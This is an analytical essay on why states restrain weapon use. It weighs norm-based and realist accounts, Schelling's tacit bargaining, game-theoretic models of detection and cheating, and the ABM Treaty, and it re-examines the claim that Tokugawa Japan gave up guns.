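Realists, who explain international politics by power and self-interest, reply that norms have no force of their own. Tannenwald attributes this position to John Mearsheimer and Stephen Krasner. Realists argue that states ban weapons they do not need, and that the strongest states write rules that suit them. They see what others call a taboo as a leader's calculation of risk. The gas ban gives this view some support, since several Arab governments complained that the great powers condemned chemical weapons, sometimes called the poor man's atomic bomb, while keeping nuclear weapons themselves.

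Tannenwald responds first with cases in which retaliation was not the main worry. The United States could have used nuclear weapons in Korea, in Vietnam and against Iraq in 1991 without fear of nuclear retaliation by its opponent. It instead accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam. Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan.

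Her other answer concerns where the norm came from. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, shows that the US government opposed the taboo for years because it wanted to remain free to rely on nuclear weapons. A worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons promoted it. These weaker states had an obvious interest in the norm, so interest is part of the explanation. But the norm is hard to describe as a tool of the strong, because the strongest power resisted it.

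Military considerations could also explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in these cases. In 1950 the American stockpile was small, and some generals feared that atomic bombs would prove indecisive in Korea and so lose their power to deter elsewhere. In Vietnam officials worried about war with China, and in 1991 the coalition could win without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that the norm had already affected some of these military facts. For instance, Truman's reluctance had slowed planning for battlefield use, and the officers who opposed using the bomb in Korea were also the ones who saw no good targets there. Her point is fair, but it makes the norm's influence very hard to separate from the military considerations.

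Tannenwald also defines realism in a way that makes it easy to refute. She takes it to say that material factors explain everything, so any sign of a norm at work refutes it. Her cases cannot refute a more moderate realism, which holds that norms matter when the stakes are low and give way when they are high. The United States could lose in Vietnam and remain a superpower, so nuclear weapons offered it a useful advantage there but not a decisive one. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson, found nuclear weapons abhorrent and later wrote that he would never have taken part in ordering a first strike, except possibly in response to a massive Soviet attack on western Europe, the case in which they might have been decisive.

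### Taboo, tradition and prudence

A long period in which nobody uses a weapon can reflect prudence, a tradition of non-use or a taboo. Prudence is a judgement, made afresh each time, that using the weapon would do the user more harm than good. A tradition adds an expectation of restraint that has grown out of past restraint. The political scientist T. V. Paul, as summarised in The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use*, argues that nuclear powers deter themselves because a state that used weapons with such terrible effects would lose its reputation. A taboo is the belief that use is wrong or unthinkable. Tannenwald stresses that the taboo is this belief, not the record of non-use, and that it sharply separates any use from none.

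Prudence, tradition and taboo restrain leaders in different ways. Let B be the weapon's added benefit over the best alternative, R the expected harm from retaliation, and C the harm to the user's reputation. A prudent leader uses the weapon if B > R. A leader who respects a tradition against using it does so if B > R + C. A leader who holds a taboo rules out the weapon without weighing B, R or C.

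Suppose B = 3, R = 6 and C = 4. All three leaders refrain, so an outside observer cannot tell them apart. If the rival loses its arsenal, R falls to 0. The prudent leader then uses the weapon, since 3 > 0, but the traditional leader still refrains, since 3 < 4. Suppose engineers then produce a smaller, more accurate version that kills few civilians. B rises to 5, and C falls to 2 because the effects are less horrifying, so the traditional leader uses it too. The taboo survives only if people keep objecting to the kind of weapon rather than the amount of harm it does. Tannenwald thinks people have done so, since the stigma covers nuclear weapons of every size, but she warns that advancing technology may weaken the belief that these weapons are always disproportionate.

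The numbers are invented, and Rusk's exception suggests that even people with strong moral feelings start calculating in an extreme emergency. Surveys of the American public do not settle which attitude prevails. *Atomic Aversion* found only a weak aversion to nuclear use, which depended mostly on military usefulness, while the survey by Irregular Warfare Initiative contributors found less support for nuclear, chemical and biological strikes than for conventional ones, even when effectiveness and casualties were equal.

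The distinction between a tradition and a taboo also affects what happens after a violation. If a state uses the weapon and escapes punishment, C falls for the next state and a tradition may collapse quickly. A taboo can survive a violation if others react with outrage, as Price thinks happened over Syria. But if a defender of the theory counts both obedience and violation as signs of a taboo's strength, the theory cannot be refuted. A fair test would specify in advance what would count as decay, such as a government openly justifying its use of the weapon and keeping its allies.

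### When culture favours a weapon

Beliefs about weapons can also encourage their use. Legro's theory implies this, since a service that takes pride in a weapon will look for chances to use it. Tannenwald describes a subtler "permissive effect," in which condemning one kind of weapon can make others seem acceptable by comparison. In the 1991 Gulf War the coalition ruled out nuclear weapons but used fuel-air explosives, which military officials likened to a small nuclear explosion.

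Prestige can also influence which weapons a country buys. Brazil planned fairly small battleships in 1904, then changed its order after Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete. British yards delivered two of the new type in 1910, when only a few of the great naval powers had any. Brazil was a rival of Argentina, but its leaders also wanted ships that matched the rank they claimed for their country. The navy was not ready for such ships. In November 1910, sailors who were still subject to flogging seized both and turned their guns on Rio de Janeiro. When Brazil offered the two ships to Britain during the First World War, the Royal Navy declined them because of their poor condition.

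Brazil began the dreadnought race with a purchase it made partly for prestige. Argentina and Chile responded by ordering two dreadnoughts each, apparently because competition forced them to.

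## The view that restraint is a bargain between rivals

Brazil lost its lead once Argentina and Chile also ordered dreadnoughts, and all three countries had large bills to pay. They would probably have been better off if none had bought any. People who see restraint as a bargain start from situations like this. They argue that each state holds back only as long as its rival does, so neither government has to find the weapon immoral or trust the other's intentions.

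On this view, as on the competition view, states adopt weapons for fear of falling behind, but two rivals can sometimes remove that fear by both holding back.

### Limits that enemies find without talking

Enemies can reach such a bargain without negotiating, even during a war. The American economist Thomas Schelling explained how in a 1957 article that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980). Two people who had to divide $100 without communicating could settle on equal shares, because each would expect the other to choose them. Similarly, two armies may stop at a river because both can see it is the obvious place to stop.

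Schelling concluded that an unspoken limit has to differ in kind from the alternatives, since a difference of degree gives the two sides nothing to settle on. "No gas" is clear, but "some gas" leaves each side guessing how much the other would accept, where and against whom. For the same reason, the line between atomic and other weapons worked better in the Korean War than a limit on the size of atomic bombs would have. When the United States helped the French army in Indochina, it sent equipment but no troops, a limit its opponents could also recognise.

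Both sides may keep a limit of this kind even if it is arbitrary or suits one side better, because if they break it they may not find another in time to stop the war from growing. In a later book, *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that any understanding about gas in the Second World War was "enforceable only by threat of reciprocal use" (reproduced in Isegoria, *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, 2026). He thought the Geneva Protocol could not explain the restraint by itself and merely gave both sides a rule they could keep if they chose.

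Moral beliefs still have a role in this account. Schelling suggested that ideas of fairness and public opinion have force partly because each side can use them to predict what the other expects. If so, the stigma against gas that Price traced back to 1899 may have helped even governments that felt no disgust at it, by giving them a limit that both sides could recognize. The bargain view is therefore compatible with the norm view's account of where a limit came from, but not with its account of what happens once a rival crosses it.

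The political scientist James Morrow studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. According to Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and he concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare." Reciprocity does not explain everything, because democracies' domestic institutions made them somewhat more likely to keep obeying a treaty that their opponent had broken. This is indirect evidence about weapons, since the laws of war also cover matters such as the treatment of prisoners.

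### The repeated game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the bargain precise. Suppose two rivals decide in every round whether to adopt a weapon or refrain from it. Each state's payoff in a round is one of four numbers:

- T if it adopts the weapon while its rival refrains
- R if both refrain
- P if both adopt
- S if it refrains while its rival adopts

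Each state would most like to adopt the weapon alone (T), followed by neither state adopting it (R), both adopting it (P), and only its rival adopting it (S). Both prefer R to P because if both adopt the weapon, they pay for it and run extra risks while the balance between them stays the same. In a single round, though, each state does better by adopting the weapon, whatever the other does, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S. Both therefore adopt it and receive P, although both would have preferred R. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it would support the competition view if rivals met only once.

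Rivals usually meet many times. Suppose that each refrains until the other adopts the weapon, and then adopts it for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. A government that expects to lose office soon, or doubts that the rivalry will last, has a low δ. Refraining for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T once and P from then on, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Refraining is at least as good when

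δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With R = 3 and P = 1, a modest temptation of T = 4 requires δ to be at least 1/3, or 0.33. A large temptation of T = 10 requires δ to be at least 7/9, or 0.78. S does not appear in the condition because a state considering cheating does not expect to be the one left behind.

Restraint also depends on how quickly cheating is discovered. If a round is one year, δ is 0.95, and the rival needs n years to notice the cheating and respond, then the cheater receives T for n years and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With T = 10, restraint holds with a four-year delay (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81) but fails with a five-year delay (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

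### When cheating wins for good

This calculation assumes that the victim of cheating can still retaliate, but a state that secretly acquires a decisive weapon may defeat its rival first. If the winner receives a payoff of W in every later round, cheating successfully is worth W/(1 − δ) and refraining is worth R/(1 − δ), so δ cancels out of the comparison. When W is greater than R, a government gains by cheating however patient it is.

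Restraint then depends on catching the cheater before the weapon pays off. Let q be the probability of doing so, and suppose that the rival responds by adopting the weapon too, which leaves the cheater with P. In an average round cheating is worth qP + (1 − q)W, and it does not pay if

q ≥ (W − R)/(W − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and W = 10, the rival must have at least a 0.78 chance of catching the cheater in time. The figure is the same as before because the formula has the same form, but it now measures how good the rival's intelligence must be, and the cheater's patience cannot make up for poor intelligence.

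| Payoff from winning (W) | Detection needed if a race costs little (P = 1) | Detection needed if a race is disastrous (P = −5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

A bargain can hold with less reliable detection when both governments dread an arms race, because a cheater who is caught then loses more. But as W grows, the required probability of detection approaches 1 in either case. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a bargain over a decisive weapon needs much better information than a bargain over a useful one.

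### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that both rivals prefer mutual restraint to a race. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that this is false of the United States and its main opponents, because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and they want to overturn it. A government that expects to win a race prefers racing (P) to mutual restraint (R), and no amount of monitoring will make restraint attractive to it. Trachtenberg's title is too strong, since some treaties between hostile powers have held for years, but the ranking of payoffs has to be established in each case.

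The condition also assumes that detection leads to punishment. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think-tank that also published Trachtenberg's essay, complains that the United States is reluctant to call out violations and keeps observing agreements that its opponents have abandoned. If the victim responds to a proven violation with probability r, then q × r has to reach 0.78 in the example above. A government whose intelligence service catches nine cheaters in ten must therefore respond to at least 86 per cent of the violations it detects.

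Accidents can also break down restraint. The early restraint on bombing cities in the Second World War ended after German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. In the model, each side knows exactly what the other has done, so neither punishes a mistake. Real governments have to judge whether a violation was deliberate, and Legro's work suggests that the habits of their armed services influence that judgment.

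Lastly, the model assumes that the two players already agree on what counts as adopting the weapon, but Schelling thought they had to work that out. The chapter *Thomas Schelling and War as Bargaining and Coercion* objects that even his bargaining presupposes a shared process for reaching agreements. This objection is stronger for enemies who know little about each other than for the Cold War superpowers, who each had decades to learn how the other behaved.

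### Why inspection is hard to accept

States seldom limit their arms by agreement, even though doing so could save them a great deal of money and they could meet the detection condition by letting inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspection strict enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to help an attacker. For example, an inspector who checks that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where its defences are.

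Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. In each period, arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and the monitoring state detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. A bargain saves the two sides a total value S by sparing them the race or war they would otherwise have, and the monitoring state can pass part of this saving to the other as a reward for refraining. If G is what the arming state gains from having the weapon, compared with being caught, the bargain can hold when

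δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the other state detects the attempt or because the weapon appears. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. Anything that makes arming faster or more valuable raises the level of detection the bargain needs.

Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. They add a security requirement, which is that inspections must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned to attack or out-arm the other than keep the bargain. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty needs a 0.78 chance of catching a cheater, but that inspections giving more than a 0.6 chance would expose the inspected state's air defences. Then no level of inspection meets both requirements, even though both governments would prefer the treaty to an arms race.

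Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection exposed nothing useful, a bargain would always be possible, even over a decisive weapon that one side could build quickly. A state caught cheating at once would be no better off than if it had never signed, and it would lose its reward. The simpler condition above leads to the same conclusion, since (W − R)/(W − P) is always less than 1. On this theory, decisive weapons are hard to limit because they require close inspection, which can reveal information that endangers the inspected state.

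The historical evidence is good, particularly where officials wrote frankly in private. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in plain view, but failed to limit armies and aircraft. Britain believed inspections could work, having seen them work in Germany, but refused to accept them itself. The First Lord of the Admiralty feared inspections would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" and show France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth.

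The same fear had worse consequences for Iraq. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

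Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that verify compliance without exposing other weapons. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The treaty the superpowers concluded in 1987 allowed much narrower access. At one factory a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

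Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem of inspection did not necessarily cause all of that spending, since the governments might have failed to agree for other reasons. Good monitoring was also not enough to save the naval treaties. Political changes in Germany and Japan led those countries to abandon the limits in the mid-1930s, even though everyone could still count battleships.

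### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

How hard it is to monitor a weapon depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. If the uses look alike, a rival needs closer inspection to catch cheating, and if the technology is widespread, each inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty.

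They sorted 24 kinds of weapon technology by these two features. Some technologies changed category over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| Military and civilian versions hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones and, since 1970, satellites: almost no agreements |

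Satellites moved from the most favourable category to the least. In 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and American officials were confident they could recognise an armed satellite. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it. Armies and businesses had also come to rely on satellites. Three attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, and the United States could not find an acceptable way to prove the shuttle was harmless.

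The superpowers could not agree to freeze their missile forces in 1964, but they agreed to limit them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites, which made it possible to count launchers without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe stress a change in the missiles themselves, which the Soviet Union had moved from launch pads like those of its space programme into underground silos. Both changes helped, and the evidence does not show which mattered more.

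Vaynman and Volpe sorted the technologies themselves, so another researcher might place some of them differently, and only two cases fall in the most favourable category. Their finding about the least favourable category is more robust, because that category includes several failed negotiations in which officials named verification as the obstacle. They expect military AI to fall there too.

### Conditions for a successful limit

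Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to limit weapons, from ancient prohibitions on poison to modern treaties. They conclude that a limit's success depends on its desirability and feasibility. Its desirability depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its "horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and danger to political stability. Its feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can obey it in practice, whether each side can check the other's compliance, and how many states must take part.

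These conditions match the model fairly well. Military value raises T or W, while a weapon that is terrible to face lowers P. Checking compliance raises q. A clear rule that armies can obey reduces accidents and disputes, and a small number of parties makes the situation closer to a two-player game. The legal form of an agreement seemed to make little difference, as one would expect if parties comply mainly because they fear retaliation.

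The cases support Schelling's preference for simple rules. Complete bans have generally lasted better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon against only some targets. The law before the First World War required a submarine to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it. Germany tried to comply, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. Complicated rules have succeeded mainly in American–Soviet treaties, which bound only two states and limited what they built in peacetime.

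Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important condition, and they note that most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective. Their position on decisive weapons is therefore close to the competition view. Their list is more useful as a guide for negotiators than as a test of the theory, because it does not weight the conditions and one can nearly always find a condition that a failed limit did not meet.

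### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 26 May 1972. It limited interceptors, missiles designed to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. Each superpower relied on its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. If one had built a defence that could stop the other's surviving missiles, it might have risked striking first, and the other would have built more missiles to get through. The treaty's preamble states that limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war.

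The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) met most of the favourable conditions for a bargain. It had two parties, applied in peacetime, and covered large objects that satellites could see. It allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. It banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each party was to check on the other by its own means, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. No inspector had to enter either country, so the problem Coe and Vaynman describe did not arise.

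The treaty also dealt with the danger that one side would discover cheating too late. A nationwide defence needed large radars, which took years to build. According to the U.S. Department of State's analysis, the treaty restricted these radars because they could serve as the base for such a defence. In the model's terms, these rules raised q by restricting the part of the system that was slowest to build and easiest to see.

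In 1983 American satellites found a serious violation of the treaty, a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the borders where new early-warning radars were allowed. The United States protested but did not build a nationwide defence in response, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The discovery came well before the radar could have made a decisive difference, but the correction took six years, which gives some support to the complaint about slow responses. The treaty's commission for discussing such disputes could not impose penalties, though the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits it with keeping the two governments in contact when other diplomacy broke down.

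The superpowers arguably gave up little. The interceptors of the 1970s were expensive and unlikely to stop a large attack, and the United States shut down its only permitted site in 1976. The superpowers also had self-interested aims beyond mutual restraint. Maurer (2018) shows in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the Nixon administration hoped the negotiations would bring military advantage as well as stability, and Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance over other states. The treaty is therefore good evidence that rivals can restrain each other for decades without moral revulsion at the weapon, but weaker evidence that they would do so with a weapon that already worked and could win a war.

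The end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty fits the bargain view. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia was a much weaker rival. Supporters of withdrawal wanted a limited defence of American territory, according to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, and a treaty with Russia did not restrain smaller hostile states that might acquire missiles. Mutual restraint had become less valuable to the United States. In the repeated game with T = 4 and P = 1, lowering the value of mutual restraint (R) from 3 to 2 doubles the minimum weight a player must place on the future for restraint to hold, from 0.33 to 0.67.

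President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left on 13 June 2002. Better monitoring would not have prevented this, because the United States did not need to cheat. The treaty let either party withdraw with six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

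## Have societies refused firearms for cultural reasons?

The superpowers gave up little when they limited missile defences that barely worked. Firearms are a harder test because they were changing how armies fought by the sixteenth century. If a society had mastered guns and then dropped them because its warriors found them dishonourable, culture would have outweighed a large military advantage. People who think this has happened nearly always cite Japan.

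### Perrin's account

The story comes from *Giving Up the Gun*, a short 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, summarised it for the college's alumni magazine. In 1543 Portuguese sailors landed in Japan with matchlocks, guns fired by a burning cord, and a local lord bought two. Japan was in the middle of a long civil war, and its smiths soon made excellent copies. By 1575 one army could bring 10,000 gunners to a battle, and about twenty years later Japan landed 40,000 in Korea. Perrin thought that by then Japan had probably overtaken every European country in the number and quality of its guns and the skill of its gunners, though not in artillery.

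In Perrin's account, the Japanese began to give up the gun after 1603, under the Tokugawa shoguns, the country's military rulers. The samurai, the hereditary warrior class, had spent their lives mastering the sword, spear and bow, and objected strongly to quickly trained peasants being able to shoot them dead. The government made gunmaking a state monopoly and allowed only a tiny output, so guns slowly went out of use. The Japanese took them up again only after the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with warships in 1853. Perrin's other reasons include Japanese contempt for the West's guns, Christianity and commerce, and Japan's reputation among foreigners as too strong to invade.

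Perrin hoped the story would encourage people who wanted to control nuclear weapons. Watt immediately doubted the lesson, because the events took place during a long peace in a feudal society that had closed itself to the outside world.

According to later research, guns from Southeast Asia may have reached Japan before the Portuguese did, and accounts of massed volleys at the battle of Nagashino in 1575 are probably exaggerated. But Perrin was right that the Japanese adopted the gun quickly and on a large scale. In the war of 1600, the lord of Sendai fielded a force of 1,200 gunners, 850 spearmen, 420 horsemen and 200 archers.

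### What the surveys counted

Historians of Japan reject Perrin's claim that the country abandoned guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) compares his account with the findings of Japanese historians who worked from domain and village records, among them Hisashi Fujiki and Kouichi Takei. Many English-language writers date Japanese disarmament from the "sword hunt" of 1588, when the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to hand over swords, bows, spears and guns. In practice his officials concentrated on swords, so that people could recognise a warrior by what he wore. They made no concerted effort to take peasants' guns, and some orders expressly allowed peasants to shoot animals that damaged crops. In 1633 the lord of Kumamoto, in southern Japan, even punished peasants who failed to carry a short sword.

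The surviving counts show large numbers of guns in the countryside long after the supposed abandonment:

| Place | Guns held by peasants | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Major parts of Kumamoto | 1,630 in 1634 | 2,173 in 1641 |
| Matsumoto | More than 1,000 in 1687 | 200 held by the domain's warriors |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 436 among 955 households in 1745 | 586 guns in 1836 |
| Mibu | 158 in 1863 | 80 that the lord had to keep ready for the shogun in 1633 |

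Some of these comparisons are rough, because the two Mibu figures are 230 years apart and the lord's quota may not have covered every gun his warriors owned. But in Matsumoto peasants held at least five times as many guns as warriors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Japanese society had returned to the sword. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation nationwide during the Tokugawa period. Most were old but working weapons from the civil wars.

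Officials did take many guns away. In Matsumoto they inspected 1,040, let villagers keep 540 for hunting, scaring animals or self-defence, and confiscated the rest. In the larger domain of Kishū they registered about 7,000 and confiscated 8,013. Farmers held their guns under licence, and the village kept track of them. One village refused to renew a man's licence because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave the gun to someone they trusted. The authorities treated the gun as a tool that a peasant could own, or borrow from his lord, provided he never used it as a weapon.

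Peasants mostly kept to that condition, and with good reason, since an ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. Enomoto also describes an unwritten understanding between lords and peasants that neither would shoot at the other. Villagers who marched against a tax fired guns as signals and did not aim them at people. Lords feared that they would lose their standing as legitimate rulers if they shot protesters, and in the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate generally forbade it unless the protesters had also used guns. This resembles the unspoken limits that Schelling described between enemy armies, in that both sides were armed, the line was clear and crossing it risked retaliation.

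The one major exception came in 1637–38, when an estimated 14,000 peasants rose against their lords in the Shimabara and Karatsu domains and fought with guns. The government killed most of them. The lord of Karatsu took 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory, and in 1639 his successor returned the guns.

### The gunsmiths

Perrin's side has better evidence on the making of new guns. In 1607 the shogunate declared Nagahama, the district that includes the gunmaking village of Kunitomo, the only authorised centre of production. Its smiths could not move to other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without first informing the government. An official supervised them, and the shogunate paid them a stipend even when they made no guns, so that they would not need to sell in secret. MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, says that more than 1,000 craftspeople worked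 at Kunitomo at its peak, and that the village later supplied the shogunate's own armies.

The figures cited for Kunitomo's decline are hard to interpret. They give 387 guns for 1625–73 and 284 for 1706–14. These are more likely to be regular yearly orders than totals for each period, because as totals they would mean that output rose from about 8 guns a year to about 32.

The records are clearer for Sakai, a port near Osaka and the other main centre of gunmaking. Yabuta's (2023) study of the town's blacksmiths, *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶*, uses a register of orders for 1652–94. Sakai took orders for 3,883 guns in 1653, but for fewer than 500 a year by the 1690s, when it had between 70 and 100 gunsmiths. A workshop could then expect five to seven orders a year. Yabuta remarks that this slump suits the title of Perrin's book, *Giving Up the Gun*.

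During the slump, lords still paid to keep their guns in working order, a century after the last siege of the civil wars. Sakai's smiths lived on repairs for most of the years from 1708 to 1751. The records show new guns in only a few of those years, and then a few dozen at a time, but repair orders of 50 to 100 guns were common. One domain, Takatori, sent in 349 guns over four separate years.

The shogunate watched this work closely. Under a rule of 1696, smiths had to report any order for a large-calibre gun at once and orders for smaller guns every month. In 1743 the shogun's commander at Osaka castle heard that the lord of Himeji had ordered 800 new guns from two Sakai smiths. The authorities summoned and questioned both men and learned that the lord had only sent 250 old guns for repair. From then on, smiths had to submit a written statement for any order of 50 guns or more.

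### Why Japan stopped improving its guns

Perrin gave most weight to the tastes and pride of the samurai, but if anything their culture adapted to the gun. Samurai took up shooting as a martial art. Between 1608 and 1621 eight schools of gunnery produced 72 scrolls on marksmanship, and from 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a gun salute. A 1594 manual told the gunner to recite a Buddhist text so that any living thing he hit would become a Buddha. People had once thought of the gun as a common soldier's weapon without spiritual meaning, but within two generations the warrior class had given it one.

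Government controls also explain the timing of the decline better than a gradual change in samurai taste does. Orders for Sakai's guns peaked in the 1650s, half a century after the samurai had supposedly begun to turn away from firearms. Orders fell most sharply after 1657, when the shogunate restricted guns in the villages around its capital, Edo, and around 1700, after it had extended such controls to the whole country.

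The shogunate wanted to keep the warrior class distinct from everyone else, which explains why it restricted who could wear a sword in public and treated a peasant's gun as farm equipment. This aim does not explain the slump in gun orders, because the shogunate let peasants keep guns in large numbers and in 1746 allowed Sakai's smiths to make hunting guns for them.

The shogunate's questioning of two craftsmen over a rumour in 1743 suggests that it watched gunsmiths out of fear rather than contempt for guns. The shoguns believed that guns decided wars and feared that a lord would use them. Japan had some 260 lords with their own armies, and some of the most powerful, such as the Shimazu of Satsuma and the Mōri of Chōshū, came from families that had fought against the Tokugawa in 1600.

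These controls would have been reckless if a foreign invasion had been likely, but Japan had no serious war at home or abroad for more than two centuries after 1638. With no battle losses to replace and no enemy to outgun, it also needed few new guns. If 175,000 guns each lasted a hundred years, the whole country would have needed about 1,750 replacements a year, and fewer if owners repaired old ones.

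Peace was probably the most important cause, because it meant the other policies had few drawbacks. But peace alone might not have produced the same result, since a shogun with no reason to fear his lords might have let smiths sell guns freely, and some lords would have bought them.

Japan did pass up further development of its firearms. The Japanese had known since 1643 about the flintlock, which uses a spark from a flint instead of the matchlock's burning cord, and in 1721 a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun Yoshimune. They treated flintlocks as gifts and curiosities and kept using matchlocks. This is the closest thing to a rejection of a firearm in the Japanese record, and it did Japan little harm as long as no likely enemy had flintlocks either. It fits Dafoe's theory, in which the pressure to adopt new weapons is weak where war is rare.

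Enomoto traces modern Japan's strict gun laws to the Allied occupation after 1945, when the occupiers ordered a reluctant Japanese government to disarm the population. Other commentators have attributed the laws to the samurai's supposed distaste for guns.

### The return of a foreign threat

Japan began to rearm well before Perry arrived. The Inoue family, gunsmiths in Sakai, left more than 20,000 documents, including order books from 1752 to 1871. Yabuta (2024) published the earliest of these books in *堺鉄炮鍛冶井上関右衛門家所蔵資料選*. The entries for 1752–58 list 758 guns, including repairs, of which about 150 were for peasants and hunters. New orders rose from around 30 a year at the start to more than 200 by the early 1840s, mostly from warriors. Customers also began to ask for heavier weapons, and by the later 1840s some wanted guns that fired a ball of about 380 grams.

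The Inoue books may exaggerate the revival, because the family was taking business from other gunmakers. *3次元CGによる火縄銃製作の可視化* (Hayashi 2024), a digital reconstruction of how smiths made matchlocks, notes that Sakai's five old gunmaking houses declined in the same period. But Sakai as a whole took orders for more than 1,500 guns in 1861–63, so the growth was not confined to one workshop.

Yabuta attributes the revival to alarm about Russian ships in the north and a government campaign to encourage the arts of war. Kaji, in *高島流砲術の形成過程における長崎オランダ商館の役割と貢献*, describes another response to the same alarm. In Nagasaki, the Takashima family combined an older Japanese style of gunnery with Dutch artillery methods and infantry drill, using equipment and books that came through the Dutch trading post.

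Most of the new guns were still matchlocks, and Perry's visit made it clear that they were out of date. Two of the strongest domains learned this in battle, when Western ships bombarded Satsuma's capital, Kagoshima, in 1863 and fought Chōshū at Shimonoseki in 1863–64. After 1865, orders for Sakai's matchlocks collapsed as European rifles replaced them. After neglecting its guns for two centuries, Japan changed its armies' standard weapon in little more than a decade.

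That speed counts against any deep cultural refusal, since a people who despised guns would have taken longer to accept them. Because of the delay, Japan had to sign unequal treaties with the Western powers, which its leaders spent decades trying to revise. The shogunate could not afford to rearm the whole country, so it let the domains buy weapons. In 1868 forces from the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū overthrew it, so the old fear of armed lords had been reasonable.

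### The Mamluks and the Ottomans

The Mamluks of Egypt and Syria were soldiers whom dealers had bought as boys north of the Black Sea and in the Caucasus and sold to Cairo, where they trained for years as mounted archers and lancers. They ruled Egypt from 1250, and their cavalry beat the Mongols and the Crusaders in the thirteenth century. In August 1516 the Ottoman sultan Selim I defeated them at Marj Dabiq in northern Syria, and by April 1517 he had taken Cairo and hanged the last Mamluk sultan.

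The classic explanation of the Ottoman victory over the Mamluks comes from Ayalon's *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Kingdom* (1956). Ayalon argued that the Ottomans won chiefly because of their firearms, and that the Mamluks had too few because their horsemen, proud of their skill, would not dismount to fight with a weapon anyone could learn. He also discussed other obstacles, but the book became famous for the argument about pride. If that argument is correct, the Mamluks are the clearest case of a ruling class that lost its state because of a cultural objection to a weapon.

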